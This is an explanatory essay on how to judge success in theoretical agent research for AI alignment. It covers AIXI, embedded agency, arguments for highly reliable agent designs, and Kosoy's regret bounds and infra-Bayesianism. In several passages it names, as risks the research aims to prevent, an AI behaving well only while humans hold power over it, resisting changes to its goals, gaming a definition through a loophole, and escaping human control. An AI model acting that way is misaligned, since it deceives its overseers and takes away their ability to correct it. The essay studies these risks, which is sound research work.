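# What counts as success for theoretical agent research in AI alignment

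## What is theoretical agent research, and why is its success hard to judge?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Theoretical agent research is a small part of it. Its researchers want a general theory of agents, mostly mathematical and partly philosophical, because they expect it to help make very capable AI safe. An agent is a system, such as a person planning a journey, that builds a model of the world and uses it to choose actions that serve goals. A thermostat reacts to temperature without modelling anything, so it is at most a borderline case, and researchers still disagree about exactly what counts as an agent.

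Alignment is a problem because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs score well on some measure. A good score in training does not establish how the system will act elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways the system could fail: the inputs may shift after training, an adversary may supply a worst-case prompt, or the reward signal may not match what the designers wanted.

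John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains in *Why Agent Foundations?* why this might call for theory. Suppose people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to bring about the good ones. The AI then aims at whatever looks good to the labellers. What looks good usually is good, but this stops holding when a powerful system optimises hard for looking good. This is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Wentworth thinks the right definition can avoid this problem. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio might require zero correlation between the leaked signal and the internal ones, but a clever eavesdropper could still extract information from subtler statistics. If the engineer instead requires zero mutual information, which captures every kind of statistical dependence, the eavesdropper learns nothing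 from the radio signal, however hard they try. Wentworth wants definitions of "goal", "optimisation" and "world model" that are equally robust.

The case for having the theory early rests on the claim that people may get only one chance to build very powerful AI safely, which would rule out the usual cycle of prototype and repair. Alex Altair, who leads the research group Dovetail, argues this in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. Wentworth grants that engineers might find a working method by luck. Markets and reputations, for example, solved the problem of making decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But if engineers succeeded by luck, they would not know which parts of their method mattered, and they might find out too late.

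### AIXI, a model of an ideal agent

Hutter introduced the best-known general theory of agents in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His model, now called AIXI, combines decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers how to predict when they are not.

At each step, AIXI acts and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI starts with no knowledge of how the environment works. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the observations and rewards, and each program gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

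AIXI then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to what actually happened and rescaling the results. Suppose program A is 10 bits long and program B is 13, so A starts out eight times as heavy. If B assigned probability 1 to the next observation and A assigned it only 1/16, B is now twice as heavy as A.

To choose an action, AIXI compares plans, where a plan specifies a response to everything that might happen. The value of a plan π is

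V(π) = Σ w(p) · R(p, π),

where the sum runs over all programs p, w(p) is a program's current weight, and R(p, π) is the total reward that the plan would earn if p were the true environment. AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest value, looks at the result, updates and repeats. Whoever sets up the model must also decide how much distant rewards count against near ones. Nobody has to add a rule for exploration: an action that clears up a useful uncertainty leads to higher rewards later, so it already scores well.

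*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that AIXI is optimal on average: no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. Hutter went further in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), calling AIXI the first complete theory of AI and comparing it to quantum electrodynamics as a complete theory of chemical processes. The comparison also suggests a limitation, since a theory can cover a whole subject in principle and still give practitioners little they can calculate with.

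AIXI ignores the limits of computation. No computer can run it, because no algorithm can exactly compute its sum over all programs. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), Hutter built a computable version that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and space l, but its running time is of the order t·2^l. When l is only 300, the factor 2^l exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Genewein and colleagues think that training a large network to predict internet text resembles a resource-limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, but they accept that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

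The model also leaves out that a real agent is part of the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be affected by anything in the game. An actual AI runs on a machine inside the world it acts on, and events in that world can alter or destroy the machine. Such an agent is called embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about, with no clean boundary between the two. AIXI cannot represent itself as embedded. Its hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same problem arises when the environment contains a second AIXI.

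Repairs exist, and they show how odd progress can look in this field. In the most direct one, the agent treats its own actions as further data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn an environment that just repeats each action back. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes this for deterministic environments. It is still unknown whether the agent would ever choose the problematic actions by itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead enlarged the set of hypotheses until it included a version of AIXI. That version still requires unlimited computation.

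### The main programmes

MIRI began agent foundations, which is research to clarify concepts such as agency, optimisation and rational decision and define them mathematically. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy is trying to develop a mathematical theory that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. In his work on natural abstractions, Wentworth studies how systems form concepts and when one system's concepts translate into another's. At Dovetail, Altair and colleagues try to turn the arguments about catastrophic risk from AI into theorems, and to find general design features that distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

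Other groups start with the networks that developers train. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants formal explanations of a network's behaviour that are precise enough to predict when an unfamiliar input will cause extreme behaviour. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates learning to the geometry of a model's possible settings, to detect when new structure forms during training. Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory of the hidden structure in processes that generate data, to interpret the geometric patterns inside networks.

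These are small efforts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a December 2025 survey of the field, lists three full-time researchers for Kosoy's agenda, between one and ten for natural abstractions, and 10 to 50 for each of the wider areas in which Timaeus and Simplex work. So for some results, most of the people who know the work well enough to assess it may be the ones who produced it.

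### Why success is hard to judge

The systems that worry these researchers most do not exist yet. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) gives three reasons for doing no experiments: there are no powerful agents to test, building one for the purpose would be too dangerous, and existing models do not show the phenomenon in question. The third reason has since weakened. Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and that found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. It is hard to deny that such systems pursue goals over long stretches of work. They are still not superintelligent, which Genewein and colleagues define roughly as more capable than large organisations of humans, and a theory that fits today's agents might fail for superintelligent ones.

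Feedback is also slow. One reader of Altair's agenda thought the subject important but asked "how would we know if we were making real progress?" Another replied that pressure for quick feedback could push people towards whatever is easy to measure, and pointed out that Einstein spent about ten years on a puzzle about light before he had a theory to show. Both comments seem right, which makes it hard to decide what to fund, because one would expect a long period without results from both deep work and work that is going nowhere. Altair estimates in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that it takes more than three months to make useful progress that one can communicate.

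Researchers also lack an agreed definition of an agent. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes an economist, a biologist and a cognitive scientist who study the same ant colony. The economist sees a market, the biologist sees living organisms, and the cognitive scientist sees an information processor. Each has a model that predicts the ants' behaviour well. Within alignment, *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) considers five notions of an agent, including a loop of observation and action, a system that recovers its state after a disturbance, and a utility maximiser. It rejects all five and proposes a sixth.

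The lack of agreed terms affects what can count as a solution. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* is the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Nobody can prove or refute it as it stands, because "agent-like" has no fixed meaning for either behaviour or structure. A mathematician could choose definitions that make it easy to prove, but people would then argue about whether those definitions were right. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that the group's problems lack well-defined success criteria, and that part of the task is to find definitions others will accept. The title of Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* is a term from Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science for a field that does not yet share concepts, theories and methods.

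Even a result that everyone accepts may do nothing for alignment. A result is good if it meets the standards of its own discipline, such as having a valid proof and a general, non-obvious theorem, but it is helpful only if it changes what somebody can do to make AI safer. AIXI's optimality theorem is good mathematics that has so far helped people who build AI only slightly. An idea can also be helpful before it is proved. Wentworth notes that the one-time pad, a method of encryption, looked secure to its users well before anyone could prove that it was. Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* concedes that it is hard to trace how a paper on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, would change the code a programmer writes at OpenAI, but the group thinks it is a mistake to look for such a direct connection.

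People disagree about how much credit good mathematics should get in advance for the chance that it will turn out to be helpful. In a long comment under Altair's *Agent foundations*, a critic puts that chance very low, arguing that people remember the few elegant theories that later found a use and forget the many that never did. A reply in the same thread points out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that counting failures ignores the value of successes such as Turing machines and information theory. This is a fair defence of theory in general, but it gives no way to recognise in advance which theories will prove as valuable. AI has made this problem more pressing because proofs are no longer scarce. OpenAI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check, so choosing which theorem would help now matters more than being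 able to prove it.

### Four standards of success

Researchers in these programmes use four standards to decide whether a piece of work has succeeded.

By one standard, the work succeeds when someone proves a theorem that every agent or learner of a stated kind has a property that matters for safety. In Kosoy's programme, for instance, researchers try to prove regret bounds, which are limits on how much reward a learner misses.

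By another standard, a theory succeeds when it correctly predicts the result of a measurement on a trained network before the measurement is made.

Some researchers try to change the concepts people use, and they succeed when people can think clearly about a subject that used to make them contradict themselves or get confused. MIRI calls this deconfusion, and Altair describes it as the only principle that guides the choice of what to work on.

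The last standard is whether the research produces a tool that an engineer can apply to a real system without caring about the theory behind it. ARC is aiming for such a tool, a method that estimates how a network's outputs will behave at least as accurately as running the network on many sample inputs would.

Some researchers ask for more than one of these. Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition of a concept such as "agent" is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition has the other properties people expect of the concept.

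## By what routes could a theory of agents make AI safer?

The right standard for a theory depends on how people plan to use it. Someone who wants to build an AI directly from a theory needs far more from it than someone who wants to describe a risk consistently. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts out the plans behind MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), which tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making from first principles, including for embedded agents and for agents that cannot work out every consequence of their beliefs. HRAD's defenders had made their case in scattered papers and forum threads, often without explaining how the mathematics would lead to a safer AI. Critics sometimes ended up attacking a position that nobody at MIRI seems to have held.

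Rice and Manheim found four arguments for research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD): incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. Incidental utility is the claim that the theory has some value for safety. The other three arguments each lead to a much stronger conclusion, that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it. Rice and Manheim report the objections to each argument but do not judge whether those objections are right.

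### Four arguments for the theory

Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, defends incidental utility. He expects the work to reveal ways an AI could fail because of a flawed decision procedure, so that developers can watch for them. Success is easy on this route, since finding one new kind of failure would be enough. But a better understanding of decision-making may also help people build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Dai has raised this objection himself, and gave it as a reason for stopping his own research on decision theory.

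MIRI's staff have mostly argued for deconfusion. Its researchers hope to learn to reason about agency, as people learned to reason about infinity and electromagnetism after being thoroughly confused about both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compares building advanced AI without this understanding to building a Moon rocket without calculus. The final theory need not be exact, as long as it helps developers foresee, notice and fix problems.

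Daniel Dewey, a sceptic who led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, gives the clearest short version of the argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). In his version, designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes, even a small mistake could be catastrophic, and people may be unable to intervene once the AI is capable enough. He and others at Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a more detailed case before settling for this one.

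Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubts that an imprecise theory could help when it is two steps removed from the AI it is meant to make safer. MIRI's theory would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to inform the design of very advanced AI. Rice and Manheim call these steps levels of indirection, and they call a theory precise if it stays useful across two or more of them, as theories in physics do. Shah expects that MIRI's theories will never be that precise. But he thinks it helps directly to clear up confusions about AI safety itself, such as the idea that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI.

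Rice first set out the arguments in a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020). In a comment on the post, Manheim disagreed with the definition of a precise theory that their joint paper later used. He thought a theory was precise if people could work out how wrong it was. Economists, for example, know that people are not perfectly rational, but they can still use a model that assumes they are, because they can begin to estimate the size of the error. By that test, an idealised theory of agents could help engineers if it came with an estimate of how far real systems depart from it.

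Precise specification requires a theory so exact that people can build an AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons because they designed the reasoning. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, expected this to become possible, though Rice and Manheim are careful not to say that he was working towards it. Rice and Manheim use P(x) to mean "we can understand and predict how the AI system x will act". Precise specification needs only ∃x P(x), meaning that P holds for at least one advanced system.

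Some critics of this route doubt that an exact theory exists. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Others doubt that anyone could use the theory. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he thought such axioms might take too many resources to apply. He gave a mature version of HRAD about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives. Much of his remaining hope that the theory would apply at all came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite different from the machine learning of 2017. Developers still train neural networks, so there is less reason for that hope now.

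Prediction would avoid this problem, because the theory would apply to whatever developers built. It requires that people can understand and predict every advanced system, including one that emerged from training without anyone designing it in detail. Wentworth, who works towards this goal, compares it to statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can predict little of interest without statistical mechanics. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* he adds that a theory of existing agents should also cover humans, so that an AI could work out what people want from physical observations of them.

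Kosoy thinks this asks too much. She cites Rice's theorem (named after Henry Gordon Rice, not Issa Rice), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Kosoy concludes that a theory needs at least some constraints on how the agent is built. Rob Bensinger of MIRI was also doubtful, but because he did not expect anyone to have such a theory in the critical period when very advanced AI is new.

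Rice and Manheim combine the three stronger arguments into a logical formula. HRAD deserves priority if AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three routes works. Because of the machine learning condition, a theorist could be entirely right about agents and still be wrong about priorities if someone else had found an easier way to make AI safe. This is also why Dewey's estimate fell from 20% to 10%.

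### Theory first, or capabilities first

Researchers also disagree about when the theory has to be ready. Kosoy compares several overall plans, or "metastrategies", and prefers the one she calls conservative. In this plan, society stops as much other work on AI capabilities as it can. Theorists develop the mathematics of agents until they can propose, with high confidence, a way to align an AI, ideally leaving the results that would make AI more powerful until last. Engineers then run tests that carry little risk even if the theory is wrong. The researchers return to the theory if a test reveals a problem, and otherwise try something slightly more ambitious, until they can deploy an AI that protects the world from dangerous ones.

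She contrasts this with the incrementalist metastrategy, which she takes to be the stated plan of the more safety-conscious AI companies. Developers advance capabilities by any means, including trial and error. They then look for a way to align the new system and check the result with experiments and interpretability tools, which are methods for studying what happens inside a network. If the check fails, they try another way to align the same system, and once a check succeeds, they move on to the next advance.

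Kosoy has three main objections to incrementalism. News of an advance may reach careless developers before anyone has aligned the new system. Progress may come in jumps, making methods that worked on one system useless on the next. And developers may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded, since an AI could behave well only while people have power over it.

The last objection gives theory a use even within the incrementalist plan. Developers who rely on an interpretability tool need some reason to trust it, and Kosoy asks where that reason would come from without a theory or another reliable measurement. For an incrementalist, a theory could therefore succeed by justifying trust in a measuring tool, even if nobody could use the theory to build an AI.

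Kosoy accepts that the conservative plan fails if someone else builds dangerous AI first, and that the theory still has a long way to go. Other developers have not stopped, so the plan's first step has not happened. In a comment under Rice's post, she described her preferred plan and two fallbacks, and said she would use the best one available when competing projects became too dangerous to ignore. Plan A is a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm, with either a proof that the algorithm is aligned or evidence as solid as that behind modern cryptography. In Plan B, the proof covers only an impractical algorithm, and informal arguments and experiments suggest that a related practical algorithm is just as safe. In Plan C, theorists have rigorous models of every way the AI could fail, and less formal reasons to think that a particular algorithm avoids them. Shah was more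 optimistic about these plans than about HRAD, because each concerns the AI that people would eventually build.

### Can engineers avoid the foundational questions?

Wentworth thinks labels alone cannot teach an AI the goals people intend. Mistaken labels teach it to aim for whatever looks good to people. He also writes in *Why Agent Foundations?* that even if every label is correct, the AI may learn a goal that agrees with the labels in training and departs from them elsewhere. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproducing, but humans invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

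To deal with mistaken labels, engineers would need a robust definition of human values, or at least a reliable way to direct an AI towards them. To catch a wrongly learned goal, they would have to find it in the trained system, which requires knowing what a goal is. Wentworth calls robust definitions of this kind True Names. He argues that people who look for them soon have to ask what optimisation, abstraction and world models are, whichever alignment plan they started from.

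*The Plan* (John Wentworth, 2025) turns this into a sequence of steps. Researchers clear up confusions about agency and abstraction, use the results to build interpretability tools that keep working on new systems, search an AI's concepts for a good target, and redirect the AI towards it. AI might do some of this research, but Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck, because somebody has to tell real progress from work that only looks like it. One reader doubts the step of choosing a target, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI might have no natural equivalent.

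Wentworth's argument is strong against any plan in which a powerful AI pursues a fixed target as hard as it can, since even a small flaw in the target then matters a great deal, but it is weaker against plans that don't involve this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has such a plan, which starts from a more modest definition of success. He considers the alignment problem solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and have avoided a loss of control, in which AIs acting against human intentions become the dominant actors on the planet.

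This does not require people to know how to build even more powerful AI safely, or how to keep up with the most reckless developers. They don't have to be safe forever, or even for the next few decades. The AI also doesn't have to share all the values that people would hold after ideal reflection.

Each omission reduces what the theory has to provide. If an AI only has to follow instructions and accept correction, nobody needs a True Name for human values. One seemed necessary on the view that a superintelligence would pursue its goals without limit and resist any change to them, so the goals had to be exactly right from the start. Carlsmith does not assume this. The theory also doesn't have to cover every future AI, because the first safe superintelligence could help people align its successors, or warn them that it did not know how.

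Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that an AI has to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, so the theory need not even cover everything that one AI might do. In Rice and Manheim's notation, he needs P(x) to hold for at least one system x, as in precise specification, but only over a limited range of situations. He also accepts a system produced by ordinary training.

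The remaining problem is still hard because nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world. People have to infer what it would do from how it behaves in safer situations, and they have to be right the first time. Carlsmith would rely on very large numbers of behavioural experiments and on tools that make an AI's reasoning visible. He regards a move away from machine learning as one option among several. But he thinks that by the time people build full superintelligences, they will probably need a mature science of how to control an AI's motivations. That science would mainly be a theory of how trained networks behave in new situations, and a theory of ideal agents might contribute little to it. Carlsmith also admits that a solution in his sense might not prevent a catastrophe, for instance if another developer's AI had already escaped.

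### One definition, judged on each route

Suppose a mathematician finds a precise definition of "goal" that determines, for every program, which goals it has, if any. Suppose researchers also agree with the results for thermostats, chess engines and language models. Altair is looking for something similar. One question in *My research agenda in agent foundations* is how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent.

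Defining what it means for a program to have a goal does not give us a method for checking whether a program has one. Suppose the definition depends only on a program's behaviour, and a checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the goal of disabling its off switch. For any program q, we can write a program p that silently runs q, then tries to disable the switch if q finishes. If q never finishes, p never does anything, so it does not have the goal. The checker's answer for p would therefore show whether q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every q, so the checker cannot exist.

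Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so a definition based on a program's internal structure might avoid it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a neural network that always answers after a fixed number of steps, because one could in principle try every input. Trying them all is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 different prompts that are 1,000 fragments long.

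The definition succeeds by the standard of incidental utility as soon as it helps someone describe one failure more clearly. It succeeds at deconfusion if people who argued about whether language models have goals can now say exactly what they disagree about, and if developers make better decisions as a result. Shah's worry about indirection is weaker here than usual because the definition applies directly to AI systems.

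For precise specification, this is half of a success, because designers could state exactly what they want the AI to aim for but would still need a way to build a capable AI that aims for it. The limits on checking matter less to designers, since they need only one program that works. People can write programs that they are able to verify, even though they cannot verify arbitrary ones, as noted in the discussion under *We are confused about agency*.

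The definition seems best suited to prediction, but it can't help predict what a trained network will do until someone can apply it to the network, at least roughly. Even then, a goal alone does not determine an action. Someone who wants to catch a train may still go to the wrong station. Wentworth would also want to know whether the definition holds up under optimization pressure. If developers trained an AI until it had no bad goals according to the definition, and the AI had only found a loophole, the definition would not be a True Name.

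Under Kosoy's conservative plan, the definition is progress at the theoretical stage, because theorists could use it to state what it means for an AI's goals to match a user's and then try to prove that they match, but it would not yet justify a test. An incrementalist would have little use for the definition until someone turned it into a measurement, which could then expose an AI that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

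For Carlsmith, the definition is more general than it needs to be. It would be more useful to him to have a crude method that reliably detected one AI's plans to escape human control, in the situations that AI would face, even if the method gave nonsense for every other program.

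## When does a theorem or a regret bound count as progress?

Once theorists have defined an agent or a goal, they can try to prove something about whatever fits the definition. In Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, the theorem they most often want is a regret bound. Regret is the reward a learner misses compared with the best policy it could have followed had it known the environment. Over T rounds it is

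R(T) = T·V* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where V* is the best policy's expected reward per round, r₁ is the learner's reward in round 1 (and so on), and E stands for the expected value.

Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines in each of 1,000 rounds. Learning theorists call the machines arms and the problem a bandit. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, but the learner doesn't know these numbers. A player who knew them would always choose A and expect to win 600. A learner that picks at random expects to win 550, so its regret, the expected shortfall, is 50.

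A better learner tries each arm 100 times and then sticks with the one that gave more reward. Its 100 tries of B add 100 × 0.1 = 10 to its regret. B also has about an 8% chance of giving more reward in the first 200 rounds, in which case the remaining 800 rounds add another 80. The expected regret is 10 + 0.08 × 80, or about 16.

How regret grows with the number of rounds, T, matters more than its size after 1,000 rounds. Random choice loses an average of 0.05 per round, so after a million rounds the regret is 50,000 and the learner has learned nothing. The learner that tests has a milder version of this problem if it always stops after 100 tries, because its 8% risk of settling on B adds an average of 0.008 per round to its regret for ever. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A learner whose regret is at most √T loses an average of at most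 about 0.03 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. It has learned the pay-offs in the sense that it ends up doing nearly as well as someone who knew them from the start.

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on regret that holds in every environment of a stated class, whereas AIXI is only optimal on average across environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives three reasons for wanting more than average optimality. First, people live in one universe, and a good average over many imaginary ones does not establish that an agent will do well in this one. Second, a bound shows how much data an agent needs, which matters if the plan is for an AI to learn human values within a practical time. Third, evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can design rockets, which Kosoy takes as a hint that intelligent agents have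 some such guarantee.

### Traps, passwords and worlds too big to imagine

No useful regret bound holds for an agent as general as AIXI. Kosoy gives three reasons.

One obstacle to low regret is that the world contains traps, which are choices nobody can undo. For example, an agent might face two doors that lock behind whoever goes through. In one world, the left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per round, and the right door leads to a room that gives nothing. In another world, the rooms are swapped. Over T rounds, an agent that goes left with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. Being clever doesn't help, because the agent can't tell which world it is in before it chooses.

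Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually assume that traps do not exist. Kosoy points out that this is obviously false in a world with cliffs. Other agents make the assumption even less realistic, since they remember how they have been treated. The assumption is especially problematic for alignment because a permanent loss of human control is a trap, so a theorem that excludes traps doesn't cover the event the research is supposed to prevent. One alternative is to start with actions known to be safe, let the agent use them to discover more safe actions, and compare it only with the best policy it could have discovered this way. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary regret bound, but an agent might be able to meet it.

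Ruling out traps does not guarantee small regret, even in a world that is simple to describe and quick to move around in. In the password game, an agent enters n binary digits at a terminal, one at a time. After a wrong password, it starts again from a blank screen. After the right one, it earns a reward of 1 per round for as long as it stays logged in. The rules take a few lines to describe, and the password adds n bits. An agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in about n steps.

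The agent can only guess the password. A 20-bit password has about a million possibilities, so the agent needs about 500,000 attempts on average, or 10 million key presses. Each extra bit doubles the number of attempts, and a 100-bit password takes around 10³⁰. A bound that covers every n-bit password therefore has to grow like 2ⁿ, even though the description grows only like n.

Kosoy attributes the problems of traps and passwords to the usual form of the guarantee rather than to the agent, since no other agent could do better. Part of the work in this programme is therefore to find out what to try to prove, and a theorist can make progress on that before proving any bound.

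The remaining obstacle may be a fault in how theorists define the agent. Most regret bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. A real agent can usually only use hypotheses it can simulate, and an embedded agent is part of a world too big for it to simulate.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two learners, Alice and Bob, who play a known game without knowing each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But to do well against everything in H, Alice may need a strategy too complicated to be in H, which would make Bob's assumption about her false. The grain of truth problem, which is still open, is to find a general and natural class containing learners that do well against everything in it. MIRI's enlarged version of AIXI avoids this problem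 with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what such agents will do. Many oracles are possible, and Kosoy objects that all the agents must share the same one, as if somebody had coordinated their designs.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which modifies Bayesian decision theory for agents whose environment may not exactly fit any hypothesis they can consider (AXRP 2021, a podcast on which Kosoy explained it). An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen after each action, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions and leaves open which of them applies. The one that applies may change from round to round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions.

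*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but not of the people in the house, who may react to the robot in ways it can't predict. A hypothesis can be precise about the furniture while remaining vague about how the people will behave.

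The agent values each action by the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows. Suppose that, according to the true hypothesis, the robot gets through the kitchen with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on who is standing there, and through the hall with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The kitchen is worth 0.4 and the hall 0.5, so a robot that knew the hypothesis would take the hall. In symbols, for a hypothesis M the value of action a is

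f(a) = the minimum, over all distributions μ in M(a), of the expected reward under μ,

and regret is the amount by which the learner falls short of T·max f(a), in the worst environment consistent with M.

Over 1,000 trips the robot's benchmark is 500. If the people in the kitchen had always stepped aside, that route would have succeeded 900 times, but the robot incurs no regret for falling short of that. Appel and Kosoy gave up the comparison with the best action in hindsight because, in some environments of this kind, no learner can avoid regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. But the pessimism applies only to what a hypothesis leaves open. If several hypotheses are true of the environment, a learner with low regret does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees.

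### What the theorems establish

The 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a venue for mathematical work on machine learning, published Appel and Kosoy's paper. The paper's general theorems concern which problems of this kind an agent can learn at all. They use the decision-estimation coefficient, adapted from earlier work on ordinary hypotheses. It measures, roughly, how much an agent must lose per round while the hypotheses it has not yet ruled out differ by only a small amount ε. If this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent has a good enough estimation method, its regret grows no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

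The upper and lower bounds on regret differ. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for instance, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) (leaving aside estimation error) and the lower bound like T^(1/2). The bounds are enough to separate the learnable problems from the others, but they do not determine how fast learning can be.

Appel and Kosoy also work out two special cases. In robust linear bandits, where linear equations say which distributions each hypothesis allows, they prove a bound that grows like √T and in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class. An earlier bound of Kosoy's grew with the square of that number. The other case is closer to an agent acting in a world. The agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, in a world with S states and A possible actions, and nature picks from a set of distributions at every step. The regret is at most about

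H·√(S³·A·T),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The states and actions must be finite in number, and nature must have some way of playing that holds the agent's expected total reward to 1, whatever the agent does. Every episode starts afresh, so an irreversible mistake costs the agent one episode and no more.

The benchmark is at most 1 per episode, so regret over T episodes cannot exceed T, even without the theorem. The theorem improves on that only when T is greater than H²·S³·A. In a very small world with 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, that is 400,000 episodes. A world of ten objects that can each be in ten states has 10¹⁰ states, and the same calculation gives about 4 × 10³² episodes. Kosoy is aware of this, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes among its directions finding a language for hypotheses that exploits the structure of the world, for example the fact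 that many of its parts hardly affect each other.

Appel and Kosoy also do not address computational efficiency. Their algorithms use data well but may take impractically long to decide what to do. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a fast algorithm could achieve √T regret in the episodic case.

Kosoy and Pathak found a version of the linear bandit problem that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), with regret that grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T for this version. The result holds only under narrow conditions, since the available actions must form a ball and so must the possible outcomes. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions), the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer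 scientists doubt. The problem also becomes hard if the actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In most of these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak conclude that their special case lies at the boundary of what is tractable.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without rewards. The learner predicts a set of possible answers, and is right if the set includes what happens and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a messaging app that suggests emojis should offer the one the user wants and none that would make no sense in the conversation.

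In classical online learning, the number of mistakes a learner must make over N rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that the ambiguous version adds a third possibility, growth like √N, up to logarithms. A simplified version of one of her examples shows why. Suppose one button on a large panel always turns on a light, and every other button may or may not do so. Each round somebody presses a button, and the learner predicts either "on" or "on or off". If a button has worked every time so far, the learner can't know whether it is the one that always works.

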